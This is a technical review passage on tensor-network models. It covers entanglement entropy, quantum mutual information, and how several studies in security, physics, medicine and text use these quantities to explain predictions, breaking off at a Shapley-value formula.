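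Let A be everything to the left of a bond. The eigenvalues of A's density matrix are the squares of the Schmidt values at that bond. Physicists call these eigenvalues, or their negative logarithms, the entanglement spectrum, and they call the entropy E of the eigenvalues the entanglement entropy of the cut. A Born machine is described by a single table of amplitudes, so its total entropy is zero, the two sides of a cut have equal entropies, and the quantum mutual information between them is 2E. A bond has at most χ Schmidt values, so E is easy to compute even when each side has hundreds of features.

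The spectrum gives the number and size of the Schmidt patterns but not their content. At either bond of the parity chain, the spectrum is ½ and ½, so E is 1 bit, the same as for two bits that always agree. In the earlier model that added two digit shapes with equal weight, the spectrum is 0.94 and 0.06, and E is 0.32 bits, because the two shapes overlap heavily.

### Two independent bits

If two independent bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four strings have probability 1/4. Every amplitude must then have size 1/2, but each can be positive or negative. If all four are positive, every entry of the first bit's density matrix is 1/2, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and its entropy is zero. If only the amplitude of 11 is negative, the off-diagonal entries become (1 − 1)/4 = 0, so both eigenvalues are 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit.

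The quantum mutual information is zero in the all-positive version and 2 bits in the other, the largest possible value for two bits. *Learning quantum models from quantum or classical data* (Kappen, 2018) finds the same 2 bits for a pair that always agrees. Yet the two bits here are independent in both versions, and no amount of data can distinguish the versions, because the likelihood depends only on the probabilities. Complex amplitudes allow every value in between. If the amplitude of 11 has a phase of 90 degrees, the entropy is 0.60 bits.

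Ran and Su describe the entanglement entropy between two parts as the information you gain about one part by knowing the other. The version with a negative sign is a counterexample, since its entropy is 1 bit but knowing the value of one bit gives no information about the other.

The discrepancy grows with the number of features. An appendix to the physics paper *Quantum Disentangled Liquids* (2013) considers a table in which all strings are equally likely and every sign is random. It uses the second Rényi entropy, −log₂ Tr(ρ²), which is never larger than the von Neumann entropy. For 20 bits cut in half, its formula gives about 9 bits. Making every sign positive leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the entropy to zero. The all-positive table fits in a chain of bond dimension 1, while the random-sign table needs a bond dimension of at least 512 at the middle cut.

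The reason is that Tr(ρ²) is a sum of products of four amplitudes. It is largest, and the Rényi entropy smallest, when no product is negative. *Many-body Localization Transition in Rokhsar-Kivelson-type wave functions* (2015) notes that adding random signs to strictly positive amplitudes can only raise the entropy. In *Entanglement and the Sign Structure of Quantum States*, Grover and Fisher (2014) gave the amplitudes random sizes but kept them all positive. The second Rényi entropy stayed near 1.3 bits regardless of system size, but the von Neumann entropy still grew with the number of features, at about 36% of the rate for random signs.

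One could therefore adopt positive amplitudes as a convention, which would make every entropy a function of the probabilities alone. Cheng, Chen and Wang (2017), in *Information Perspective to Probabilistic Modeling*, call phase information irrelevant to modelling a dataset, and Kappen sets the phases to zero in his experiments on classical data. But ordinary training of a Born machine does not enforce this convention. A small bond dimension rules out tables as entangled as the random one, but it does not always favour positive signs. For example, a table of amplitudes cos(a − b) needs a bond dimension of only two, and removing the minus signs usually increases the bond dimension it needs.

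### Two bits of a parity string

The parity chain shows a different problem, which remains even with positive amplitudes. Any two of its three bits are independent, since all four combinations are equally likely. To find the density matrix of the first two bits, we sum over the third. The strings 00 and 11 both require a third bit of 0, so their amplitudes overlap, as do those of 01 and 10. In the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the matrix is ¼ times

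| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the joint entropy is 1 bit. Each bit alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the quantum mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The diagonal entries give a joint Shannon entropy of 2 bits and a classical mutual information of zero.

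| Pair of bits | von Neumann entropy of one bit | Classical mutual information | Quantum mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all amplitudes positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, one amplitude negative | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always equal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any two bits of a three-bit parity string | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All values are in bits, and the Shannon entropy of one bit is 1 in every row.

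The choice of signs never changes the last row for three bits, but it matters again for longer strings. With 20 bits and positive amplitudes, any pair of bits still has 1 bit of quantum mutual information, and the middle cut has an entanglement entropy of 1 bit. With random signs, the off-diagonal entries nearly cancel, so the pair's mutual information drops almost to zero, while the entropy of the middle cut rises to about 9 bits or more. An arbitrary choice of signs can therefore lower one measure of correlation while greatly raising another.

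The parity value reflects a real property of the amplitudes, so it is not an error. The coordinates introduced earlier describe each bit by its even and odd parts. In these coordinates, the three bits are either all even or all odd, so any two agree. The quantum mutual information counts this agreement, although nobody observes a data point in those coordinates.

Kappen used such hidden correlations in learning parity. A classical Boltzmann machine with only pairwise interactions cannot learn parity, because pairs of bits carry no information about it. Kappen's quantum version also used pairwise statistics from the off-diagonal entries, and it learned a biased form of the problem almost perfectly. For ten bits, its divergence from the correct distribution was 0.00001, compared with 0.45 for the classical machine. A large quantum mutual information can therefore point to a relation among more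 than two features. But it can also come from a direct dependence between two features, or from a plus or minus sign that the data do not determine, and the value alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why low values are more informative than high ones

A low quantum mutual information has a clearer meaning than a high one. Kappen proved that classical mutual information never exceeds quantum mutual information, because deleting the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix cannot increase quantum mutual information. If a pair of variables has no quantum mutual information, the two are therefore independent.

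For a cut through the whole model, he conjectured a tighter bound, in which the classical value is at most half the quantum value, or E. He found no exception in tests on 1,000 random distributions of three bits. The conjecture follows from a lemma in *Product-state Approximations to Quantum Ground States* (2013), which shows that the mutual information between measured outcomes is at most the entropy of either part. An entanglement entropy of 0.1 bits therefore guarantees that the features on one side give at most 0.1 bits of information about those on the other, whatever the signs. But even an entropy of 5 bits does not guarantee that the features on the two sides depend on each other.

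Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this by reporting that neither measure is always larger, but they compared classical mutual information with the second Rényi entropy, which can be lower than E.

The classical mutual information equals E if the features on one side, A, determine those on the other, B. Two different values of B then never occur with the same A, so the off-diagonal entries of B's density matrix are zero and its von Neumann entropy equals its Shannon entropy. This holds for any choice of phases, and it is why both measures give 1 bit when the parity chain is cut just before its last bit. Otherwise the two can differ considerably. Kappen constructed two distributions over a pair of bits with the same classical mutual information, about 0.35 bits. E was also 0.35 bits in the distribution where one bit determined the other, but it was 0.66 bits in the second distribution.

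For one or two features, there is little reason to substitute the quantum measure for the classical one, because the same contraction gives the diagonal entries, and from them the model's exact Shannon entropy and classical mutual information. For two halves of an image, the classical calculation would require a sum over exponentially many strings, while E needs only the Schmidt values at one bond. In that case, the quantum measure is a practical upper bound on the classical one.

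### The feature map and the order of the features

The comparison so far assumes that each feature value has a vector at right angles to the others. The cosine and sine map does not satisfy this for grey pixels, because it turns brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.5 into vectors only 9 degrees apart. Its vectors have two components, so a pixel's density matrix is two-by-two and its von Neumann entropy is at most 1 bit, although a pixel with 256 grey levels can have a Shannon entropy of up to 8 bits. Sorting the brightness into 16 bins, with vectors at right angles to each other, would raise the limit to 4 bits. Entropies from models with different feature maps are therefore not comparable.

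Grey pixels also give the off-diagonal entries of ρ a meaning, because Ran and Su's formula for the probability of a brightness x, φ(x)ᵀρφ(x), depends on all the entries of ρ. In the example of the independent bits, if both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, the all-positive version assigns this input four times the probability of a black-and-white one, while the version with a negative sign assigns them equal probability. Grey images in the training data could therefore help determine the sign, which black-and-white images could not do.

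If the amplitudes stay the same, reordering the features can change the entropy of a cut but not the matrix of a given pair. In the earlier example of two pairs of matching bits, E at the middle bond is zero when each pair stays together and 2 bits when the cut separates both pairs. Retraining a chain of limited bond dimension with the features in a new order will usually change the amplitudes too, and with them every measure.

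### The entropy of a classifier

A classifier's density matrices describe its weight tensor W rather than the data. The handmade parity classifier therefore has 1 bit of entropy at each bond whether its inputs are evenly distributed or nearly all zeros.

Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020), in *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*, tested the idea that W in an MPS trained on handwritten digits approximates a "sum state", the sum of the product feature maps of all training images of one digit. They computed the sum state's Schmidt values between the top and bottom halves of the image, using up to 1,280 images of the digit 3. The values were nearly equal, so an MPS would need about as many bond values as there were images to represent the sum state. Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier had at most 120 values on that bond and still classified 99% of test images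 correctly, so it must have learned something very different from the sum state.

The entropy of the sum state describes the data poorly. *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (Convy, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) explains that the feature maps of different images are almost orthogonal, because their overlap is a product of hundreds of factors smaller than one. The entropy is therefore close to the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the images show. It is 10.3 bits for 1,280 images and could rise to 13.6 bits for ten times as many, even if the underlying distribution stayed the same.

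Martyn and colleagues then built classifiers with no entanglement between blocks of pixels. For each class, the model used a separate small tensor network for every block and multiplied their outputs.

| Block size in pixels | MNIST, training accuracy | MNIST, test accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, training accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
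| 2 × 2 | 99.97% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 99.93% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 86.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 99.98% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 87.3% |

The entropy between any two blocks is zero by design, even though a pen stroke runs through many of them and makes their pixels strongly dependent. The entropy of W therefore doesn't measure how related neighbouring blocks are in the images. The test accuracy on MNIST was well below that of the full chain, which Martyn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it came close to the 88% that an earlier MPS achieved.

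### Bond dimensions and the choice of architecture

Entropy has a firmer use in determining how large a network must be. A bond of dimension χ can carry at most log₂ χ bits of entanglement entropy, so

classical mutual information ≤ E ≤ n log₂ χ

where n is the number of bonds that the cut crosses. Convy and colleagues derive this for orthonormal feature maps. They write each probability as a squared amplitude and treat a data point as the outcome of a measurement. The bound applies for every choice of signs. An unfortunate choice can make a model need more bond values than this minimum, but no choice can reduce the minimum itself. If E is zero at a bond, the model is exactly a product of two separate parts and one can cut it there without loss.

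A chain that winds through an image row by row has only one bond between the top and bottom halves. If that bond has 250 values, the halves can share at most 8 bits of mutual information. A two-dimensional grid of tensors, which physicists call PEPS, has many more bonds across the same cut. Which network suits the data depends on how the mutual information between a square patch and its surroundings grows with the patch's side length L. Under a boundary law (or area law), it grows with the perimeter, in proportion to L, as does the number of grid bonds around the patch. Under a volume law, it grows with the number of pixels, L².

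Convy and colleagues estimated this growth by training a neural network to distinguish real images from composites, in which the patch came from one image and the surroundings from another. The more information the two regions share, the easier it is to tell real images from composites. On 700,000 greyscale photographs from the Tiny Images dataset, the estimate grew roughly linearly with the patch's side length up to about 18 pixels, which supports a boundary law. On MNIST the curve was harder to classify. As a check, they fitted Gaussian distributions to both datasets and found a clear boundary law for the photographs and for MNIST patches up to about 15 pixels wide, but the values were about five times larger than the network's estimates. The network evidently missed most of the shared information, so its estimates are better evidence of how that information grows with patch size than of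 how much there is.

They also tested a Gaussian model in which each variable on a grid depends directly only on its neighbours. It follows a boundary law, but when they shuffled the variables' positions, the growth for small patches changed to a volume law. Whether a boundary law holds therefore depends on both the data and how the features are arranged, and tables of patient records have no obvious arrangement.

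Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, measured mutual information with several estimators and shifted the images at random to reduce the influence of blank margins. They divided images into top and bottom parts, and also into patches and surroundings. The boundary between top and bottom always has the same length, so a boundary law predicts that the mutual information will plateau as the cut moves down the image. It did for MNIST but not for Fashion-MNIST or the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, although the patches in those two datasets still followed a roughly linear curve. They conclude that tensor networks may not scale well to large natural images. For Wikipedia text, the mutual information grew as the 0.82 power of the length, close to a volume law, which is a reason not to use chains for long texts.

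Cheng and colleagues tested whether such patterns help in choosing an architecture for restricted Boltzmann machines, which connect the pixels to a layer of hidden units. On MNIST, mutual information was much higher across a checkerboard cut than across a cut into halves, which suggests that most of the dependence is between nearby pixels. The machines whose hidden units each connected to a small window of the image reached the best likelihood with the fewest parameters. Densely connected machines did worse than randomly connected ones of the same size.

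The tensor network that fits images best, a two-dimensional grid, is hard to query. Lu and colleagues note that contracting it exactly is intractable in the worst case, so choosing a grid would give up the exact marginals that make an MPS attractive. Convy and colleagues suggest trees with four branches at each node as a compromise. Exact queries remain feasible on trees because they have no loops, and *Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling* (2019) found that trees outperformed MPS Born machines on its data.

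The shape of the tree can also come from the data. *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models* (2024) repeatedly reconnects a Born machine's tree, guided by the mutual information between the outputs on either side of a bond. In *Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling*, Akamatsu, Harada and Kawashima (2025) compared this method with a tree that contains no negative numbers and represents probabilities directly instead of squaring amplitudes. The nonnegative tree achieved comparable but not better likelihoods. It has no signs or phases to choose, and it can be interpreted as an ordinary probabilistic graphical model.

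## Studies that explain predictions with these measures

The most detailed attempt to explain a tensor network's decisions with probabilities, entropies and mutual information comes from computer security. Aizpurua and two colleagues released a first version in 2024 and published the study in *Neurocomputing* in 2025. All three work at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network software.

### Detecting attacks in security logs

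They trained an MPS Born machine on logs from the security company CounterCraft. Each entry records an event on a computer, including which program ran, which user ran it and which "parent" program launched it. The logs cover five days and contain 674,704 events. Only 1,007 of these belong to reported incidents, 822 of them on a single day. After encoding, each event has 23 features. They chose a bond dimension of about 120 because going beyond about 150 added training time but barely improved detection.

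The team trained the chain on the earliest 70% of the benign events, so it models normal behaviour. An event's anomaly score is its negative log-likelihood, −log P(x), and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The test set contained the remaining benign events and all the attacks. With a tuned threshold, the system flagged 83.5% of the incident events on average and 1.39% of the benign ones, and it detected every type of attack. One of the team's methods for setting the threshold involved counting how many known attacks were caught, so a company without labelled attacks could not use that method.

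They also report a "detection precision" of 92.3%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, but the other figures give a precision of only about 23%. The test set has about 202,000 benign events, so a false-positive rate of 1.39% gives about 2,800 false alarms, against about 840 correct ones. The 92.3% may come from a different threshold or definition.

The comparison with other models is less well supported. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the MPS rivals autoencoders and GANs (generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to recognise it). Their evidence is a graph of false-positive rates, which fall for the MPS as the bond dimension grows. They give no detection rates for the other models, and a false-positive rate means little without a detection rate, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive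 rate of zero. They acknowledge that autoencoders train faster.

### Explaining an alarm one feature at a time

To explain an alarm, Aizpurua and colleagues look up the model's probability for each of the event's feature values and give the improbable values as the reasons. For example, the values of feature 2, which they identify as the path of the parent program, have a mean probability of 0.87 in benign events and 0.03 in attacks. For feature 3, the user name, the means are 0.55 and 0.02. A security analyst could act on an improbable parent path, since an unfamiliar program launching other programs is a recognised warning sign.

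These probabilities explain the score only if the score depends on the features one at a time. The paper writes the probability of an event as the product of its single-feature probabilities, but this formula holds only when all the features are independent, as in a chain of bond dimension 1. The paper also states that the model does not assume independence, and a bond dimension of 120 would be unnecessary if it did. If the detector used the product, 23 separate frequency tables could replace the tensor network, but if it used the whole chain, the single-feature probabilities might not explain the score.

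In the parity chain, the string 111 has probability zero, which makes it as anomalous as possible. But each of its bits has probability 1/2, as in every permitted string, so a list of single-feature probabilities would show nothing unusual.

Conditional probabilities can reveal such combinations. In the security model, fixing feature 21 at 0 raises the probability of the most common value of feature 1 from 54% to 78%. But this is the only example in the paper, and it does not explain an alarm.

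Aizpurua and colleagues also compare each feature's probabilities in the model with its frequencies in the data. They attribute the differences to correlations between features, and observe that features with higher von Neumann entropy usually show larger differences. Correlations alone cannot cause these differences, because if a model fits its data perfectly, summing out the other features gives the observed frequencies, however strong the correlations are. The differences must come from an imperfect fit, or from counting the frequencies on data other than the training set. Strongly correlated features may be harder to fit.

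A feature's entropy can be a poor guide to how well it distinguishes attacks from benign events. Features 8, 12, 14 and 20 have high entropies, which the team reads as strong dependence on context, while features 2, 9 and 15 have entropies below 0.2. Yet feature 2 separates benign events from attacks more widely than any other feature for which the paper lists probabilities. Feature 20, near the top of the entropy ranking, has a slightly higher mean probability in attacks (0.24) than in benign events (0.16).

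A mean probability of 0.87 implies that feature 2 takes the same value in about 93% of benign events. A feature that hardly varies can't depend much on the others, so its entropy is low. But because it hardly varies, any other value is a strong sign that something is wrong. Entropy in a model of normal behaviour therefore can't be used to rank features by how much they matter for detection.

The last explanation is a map of the mutual information between every pair of features. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest using it to place related features next to each other in the chain, which would use the bonds better, and to avoid monitoring redundant features. They present the quantum formula for mutual information as a rewriting of the classical one, but the two can give different values, as they do for parity.

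### Whether the features keep their meaning

An explanation in terms of feature 2 is useful only if feature 2 corresponds to something the reader can recognize. Aizpurua and colleagues list principal component analysis among the preprocessing steps, which replaces the original columns with weighted combinations of them. A low probability for one of these combinations would not point to a program or a user.

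The results suggest that some or all of the model's inputs were not combinations of this kind. The paper gives several features the names of original columns, and feature 1 has eleven separate values with very uneven probabilities, like a categorical variable. The paper does not explain how this fits with the principal component analysis.

The feature names also seem inconsistent with the reported probabilities. Feature 4 is supposed to be the parent program's basename, which is normally the last part of its path, so a basename should be at least as common as any path that ends in it. Yet in benign events the mean probability is 0.87 for the path and 0.26 for the basename. The encoding probably merged many paths into a few values or changed the columns in some other way. An analyst would need to know what the encoding did before trusting an explanation that names the path.

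In particle physics, the inputs can be even less recognisable to a person. In *Tensor Network for Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space*, Puljak, Pierini and Garcia-Saez (2025) trained an MPS to detect unusual proton collisions in simulated data for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Each collision produces two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A neural network first compressed the measurements of up to 100 particles per jet into 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The MPS then learned the distribution of these numbers from 100,000 ordinary collisions.

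With four numbers per jet and a bond dimension of only 2, it detected one type of hypothetical new particle with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 99.5% and another with 97.3%. The AUC is the chance that a random anomaly receives a higher anomaly score than a random normal event. For a third type, it reached 69.5%, while an earlier quantum method reached 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

Puljak and colleagues do not explain individual events or compute entropy or mutual information. They could have done so, but the results would have described the compressed numbers. Relating those results to particles would require explaining the neural network that produced the compressed numbers, so applying a tractable model to the output of an opaque one does not make the whole system interpretable.

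### Heartbeats, satellite images and spam

Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (2025), in *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*, extended the security method to continuous features and to tree-shaped networks. They used three public datasets: about 5,000 heartbeats from one patient, with 140 features each; 6,435 satellite image patches with 36 features; and 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly word frequencies. The training data contained 5% anomalies, half of them artificial, and no labels. On data held back from training, the mean AUC was as follows:

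| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite patches | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree tensor network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tensor networks were competitive, but the isolation forest, which isolates unusual samples with random splits of the data, did better on the emails. The tensor networks had 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder and were slow to train, so the team chose small datasets.

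For the heartbeats, Hohenfeld and colleagues computed the expected value and standard deviation of each feature from the model and marked where one abnormal heartbeat left the expected range. The largest departure was a sharp rise and reversal near the end, which they link to an arrhythmia called premature ventricular contraction. The picture is easy to read, but calculating these statistics directly from the recorded heartbeats would give a similar range without a tensor network. Like the single-feature probabilities in the security study, the range also cannot reveal an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary.

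Their email example does take context into account. They fixed the normal-looking features of a suspicious email and computed the values the model would expect for the others. For one flagged feature, the expected value was outside the feature's usual range, so a value can be unusual overall and still fit the rest of the email. Hohenfeld and colleagues conclude that no one should rely on either calculation alone.

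They also made the only direct comparison with classical mutual information in these studies. For every pair of satellite features, they computed the quantum mutual information from both tensor networks and estimated the classical mutual information from the data. The features describe a three-by-three-pixel patch in four colour bands, so one would expect a regular pattern, and both networks showed one. The classical estimate showed the same pattern less sharply when they used only normal samples, and did not show it when they included the anomalies. This suggests that the networks had learned the structure of the normal data even though their training set contained anomalies.

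The maps were compared by eye after each was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows that their patterns are similar but not that their values are. The sharper pattern may mean that the networks filtered out noise. It may also come from the off-diagonal entries of the density matrices, which affect only the quantum measure.

### Choosing which inputs to drop

Researchers have used entropy in classifiers mainly to select features. The best-tested example is *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data* (Felser, Trenti and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021), which classifies jets by whether they came from a b quark or its antiparticle. The study used about 700,000 simulated jets from the LHCb experiment, 60% of them for training. Each jet had 16 features: its total charge, and the charge, relative momentum and distance from the jet's axis for each of five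 kinds of particle.

A tree tensor network and a dense network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.689 and 0.690. Felser and colleagues then computed the entropy of each feature in the tree and the correlations between features. Their rule was to drop features with low entropy and one of any two completely correlated features, but they gave no exact formula for combining the two criteria. They kept all three measurements of both the muon and the kaon, the charge of the pion and the total charge.

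They tested the choice of features by training new trees. With the eight selected features, accuracy on all jets fell only from 63.5% to 62.8%, and predictions were about five times faster. A tree trained on the eight discarded features was right about 52% of the time, close to guessing. A slower, independent analysis of which kinds of particle mattered gave the same answer.

This is good evidence that the selected features contain most of the useful information. It is weaker evidence about what the original tree relied on, because a retrained model can reach the same answer using different features. If two features are copies of each other, the original tree may depend heavily on one of them, yet dropping it and retraining would not reduce performance. The team also did not report results for eight random features, or for eight chosen by their classical mutual information with the correct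 answer.

The low-entropy rule has a sound basis if the class label counts as one of the indices. Zero entropy for feature x₁ then means that the weights split into two factors:

W_l(x₁, rest) = g(x₁) h_l(rest)

The factor g(x₁) is the same for every class l, so it cancels when the model turns its scores into probabilities, and dropping the feature changes no prediction. The rule fails if one computes the entropy separately for each class, because each class can then have its own factor g_l(x₁), which does not cancel. A model made entirely of such factors has zero entropy everywhere but can still use every feature.

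High entropy does not prove that a feature matters, even with the label included. Two features may be strongly entangled through a factor g(x₁, x₂) that is the same for every class, and that factor also cancels. An anomaly detector has no classes, so nothing cancels, and an independent feature still contributes its own factor to the probability. If applied to the security model, the rule of Felser and colleagues could have removed feature 2.

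They also tested the tree's Schmidt values without retraining. Discarding the smallest ones reduced the largest bond dimension from 200 to 10 and the number of parameters from 51,501 to 1,311, while accuracy on all jets stayed at 63.4% to 63.5%. At a bond dimension of 5, with 303 parameters, accuracy was 62.0%. Because the test changed the trained model itself, it shows directly that the discarded patterns hardly affected accuracy, but it doesn't show what the remaining patterns mean.

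Later work in particle physics has continued this feature selection to some extent. The review *Quantum computing for data analysis in high energy physics* (2022) describes a tensor-network classifier for top-quark jets whose entropy could help remove redundant inputs. More recent work has concentrated on speed. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) cites several projects that run tensor networks on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips used for very fast decisions. *Hardware-Aware Tensor Networks for Real-Time Quantum-Inspired Anomaly Detection at Particle Colliders* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

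Selecting features by entropy began with images. *Entanglement-guided architectures of machine learning by quantum tensor network* (2018) measured the importance of each feature by its entropy in a trained MPS. After a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image by its spatial frequencies, the classifier needed about a tenth as many inputs for the same accuracy. Much of this reduction is due to the transform, which JPEG compression uses because it concentrates most of an image's content in a few numbers.

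*Experimental realization of a quantum image classifier via tensor-network-based machine learning* (2020) went much further and kept only the three or five of 784 features with the highest entropy. Its classifier, built with single photons, still distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with more than 98% accuracy. This shows that selecting features by entropy can keep informative ones, but the task is easy, since a one usually has ink in the middle of the image and a zero does not. *Unsupervised Recognition of Informative Features via Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2022) later studied how to select features without class labels.

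### Entropy in a model of film reviews

In *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States*, Tangpanitanon, Mangkang and colleagues (2021) used entropy to explain the behaviour of a whole model rather than single predictions. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, to decide whether a film review was positive. Its only nonlinearity was elementwise multiplication, so they could rewrite it exactly as an MPS that repeats one tensor. The main dataset had 40,000 reviews for training and 10,000 for testing, each cut or padded to 50 words. They represented each word as a vector of four numbers.

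Tangpanitanon and colleagues used the entanglement entropy at the middle of the chain as a measure of how much information passes from the first half of a review to the second. With fixed word vectors, entropy and accuracy both levelled off at a bond dimension of about 20. The entropy was then about 2.5 bits, well below the maximum of 4.3 bits for a bond of that size, and the test accuracy had risen from 84.7% to 86.3%. They conclude that entropy can identify the smallest adequate model. But one could find the same size from the accuracy alone.

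A smaller dataset of Rotten Tomatoes reviews gives reason to doubt the rule. As the bond dimension rose from 1 to about 40, entropy increased and training accuracy rose from 82.2% to 99.3%, but test accuracy fell from 71.8% to 69.1%. The researchers recognise this as overfitting, yet describe 40 as the size of the minimal model because training accuracy levels off there. Entropy evidently did not distinguish useful patterns from memorised ones.

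When Tangpanitanon and colleagues trained the word vectors together with the chain, the relation between entropy and accuracy reversed. Entropy peaked at 1.17 bits at a bond dimension of 5, where test accuracy was 90%. At a bond dimension of 20, entropy was a fifth lower and accuracy had risen to 90.5%. They suggest that the word vectors had taken over part of the classification from the chain. As evidence, they show that pairs such as "boring" and "interesting" moved apart as the bond dimension increased, although this levelled off at a bond dimension of about 5, before the entropy fell.

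Trainable word vectors also make the entropy partly arbitrary. Suppose a review has two words, with vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and its score is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The weight tensor is the identity matrix, and its entropy is 1 bit. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the matching weight by 100, every score stays the same, but the entropy falls to about 0.0015 bits. A drop in entropy during training can therefore come from rescaling the word vectors, with no change in how the model uses the text. This rescaling is not possible when the word vectors are fixed.

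The study is still often cited for text. Valverde and colleagues cite it in their 2026 review article as an example of greater traceability in language processing, but the study's results concern the model's capacity and do not show why any particular review received its rating.

### How far anyone has tested the explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model's output actually depends on. One can test this by removing a supposedly important feature and checking whether the output changes more than it does when one removes an unimportant feature. The studies with enough detail to judge compare as follows:

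| Study | What it offers as an explanation | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Aizpurua and colleagues | Feature probabilities, entropy, mutual information | No test |
| Hohenfeld and colleagues | Expected ranges, conditional expectations, mutual information | Comparison by eye with classical mutual information |
| Felser and colleagues | Entropy and correlations | Retraining on the selected and the discarded features; removing small Schmidt values |
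| Tangpanitanon and colleagues | Entropy at the middle bond | Accuracy at different bond dimensions; distances between word vectors |
| Puljak and colleagues | None | Not applicable |

None of these teams removed single features from a trained model to test whether the entropy ranking predicted the change in its output. None compared its explanations with SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the features, although Aizpurua and colleagues say their approach makes additional tools such as SHAP unnecessary. The teams also ran no user studies. Hohenfeld and colleagues let experts decide which departures count as abnormal, but did not ask doctors whether the heartbeat pictures helped them.

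Wetzel and colleagues distinguish local interpretation, which concerns a single data point, from global interpretation, which concerns what matters in general. The entropies and mutual information in all these studies are global. They describe the trained model and are the same for every event, so they cannot by themselves explain why one event triggered an alarm and another did not. Only the feature probabilities and conditional expectations are local, and these are ordinary statistical quantities that don't require quantum information theory.

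The wider literature has the same gaps. Valverde and colleagues point out that interpretability lacks standard metrics and protocols, that most tests of supervised models still use small datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and that few studies systematically compare unsupervised models with modern deep generative ones. They count tensor networks among the few architectures that combine efficiency, interpretability and privacy, but report that banks and hospitals hardly use them. They attribute this partly to the field being led by physicists and mathematicians, who have often put formal understanding ahead of validation on real problems. Wang and colleagues list only three examples under interpretability in their November 2026 overview of representative work, and they call for more reproducible evaluation of tensorised models in general.

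A basic test of faithfulness would be unusually cheap for these models. To remove a feature from most detectors, one has to replace it with an average or retrain. An MPS Born machine can sum the feature out exactly, and the anomaly score then falls by

−log P(xᵢ | all other features)

One could compute this for every flagged event in the security logs and check whether the features that Aizpurua and colleagues blame are the ones whose removal stops the event from being flagged. The calculation also finds anomalies that single-feature probabilities miss. In the parity chain, removing any one bit of 111 leaves 11, which has an ordinary probability of 1/4, so the anomaly disappears.

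## Exact marginals and Shapley values

Removing a feature in this way requires its probability given all the other features. A chain can similarly compute the probability of a partial input, predict missing values or draw new samples.

### Missing values and sampling

For a feature whose value we know, we select the matrix for that value. For a missing feature, we sum over its values. Suppose the first bit of a three-bit parity string is 0 and the second is missing. The probability that the third bit is 1 takes four steps:

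1. The first bit selects the row (1, 0). Multiplying its transpose by the row gives a matrix L with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
2. Summing over the second bit gives I·L·I + X·L·X = I.
3. The last tensor's column for a one, applied on both sides of I, gives 1. With the squared factor of 1/4, the probability that the first bit is 0 and the third is 1 is 1/4.
4. The column for a zero also gives 1/4, so the conditional probability is ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = 1/2.

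If we then learn that the second bit is 1, step 2 reduces to X·L·X, which has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The column for a one still gives 1/4, but the column for a zero gives 0, so the third bit must be 1.

The number of steps does not depend on how many values are missing. If half the pixels of a black-and-white digit are missing, one pass along the chain accounts for all of the roughly 10^118 ways to fill them in. Ran and Su cite studies that use such conditional probabilities to repair damaged data, and to classify data by treating the class label as the missing value.

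We can sample the features in order, drawing the first from its marginal distribution, the second from its distribution given the first, and so on. For three-bit parity, the first two bits are coin tosses, and they determine the third. In right-canonical form, everything to the right of the current feature sums to the identity, so we only need to carry a single row along the chain. Sampling a 784-pixel digit then takes about 98 million multiplications at a bond dimension of 250. Each sample is independent of the last, whereas a Boltzmann machine usually produces a sample by making many small random changes to an earlier one.

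Some questions remain difficult, such as finding the single most probable completion of an image. This requires a maximum instead of a sum, and a maximum cannot in general be moved inside a product of matrices.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides one output of a model among its features. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, and SHAP applies it to predictions. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in a subset S keep their values and the others come from a background distribution. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

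φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

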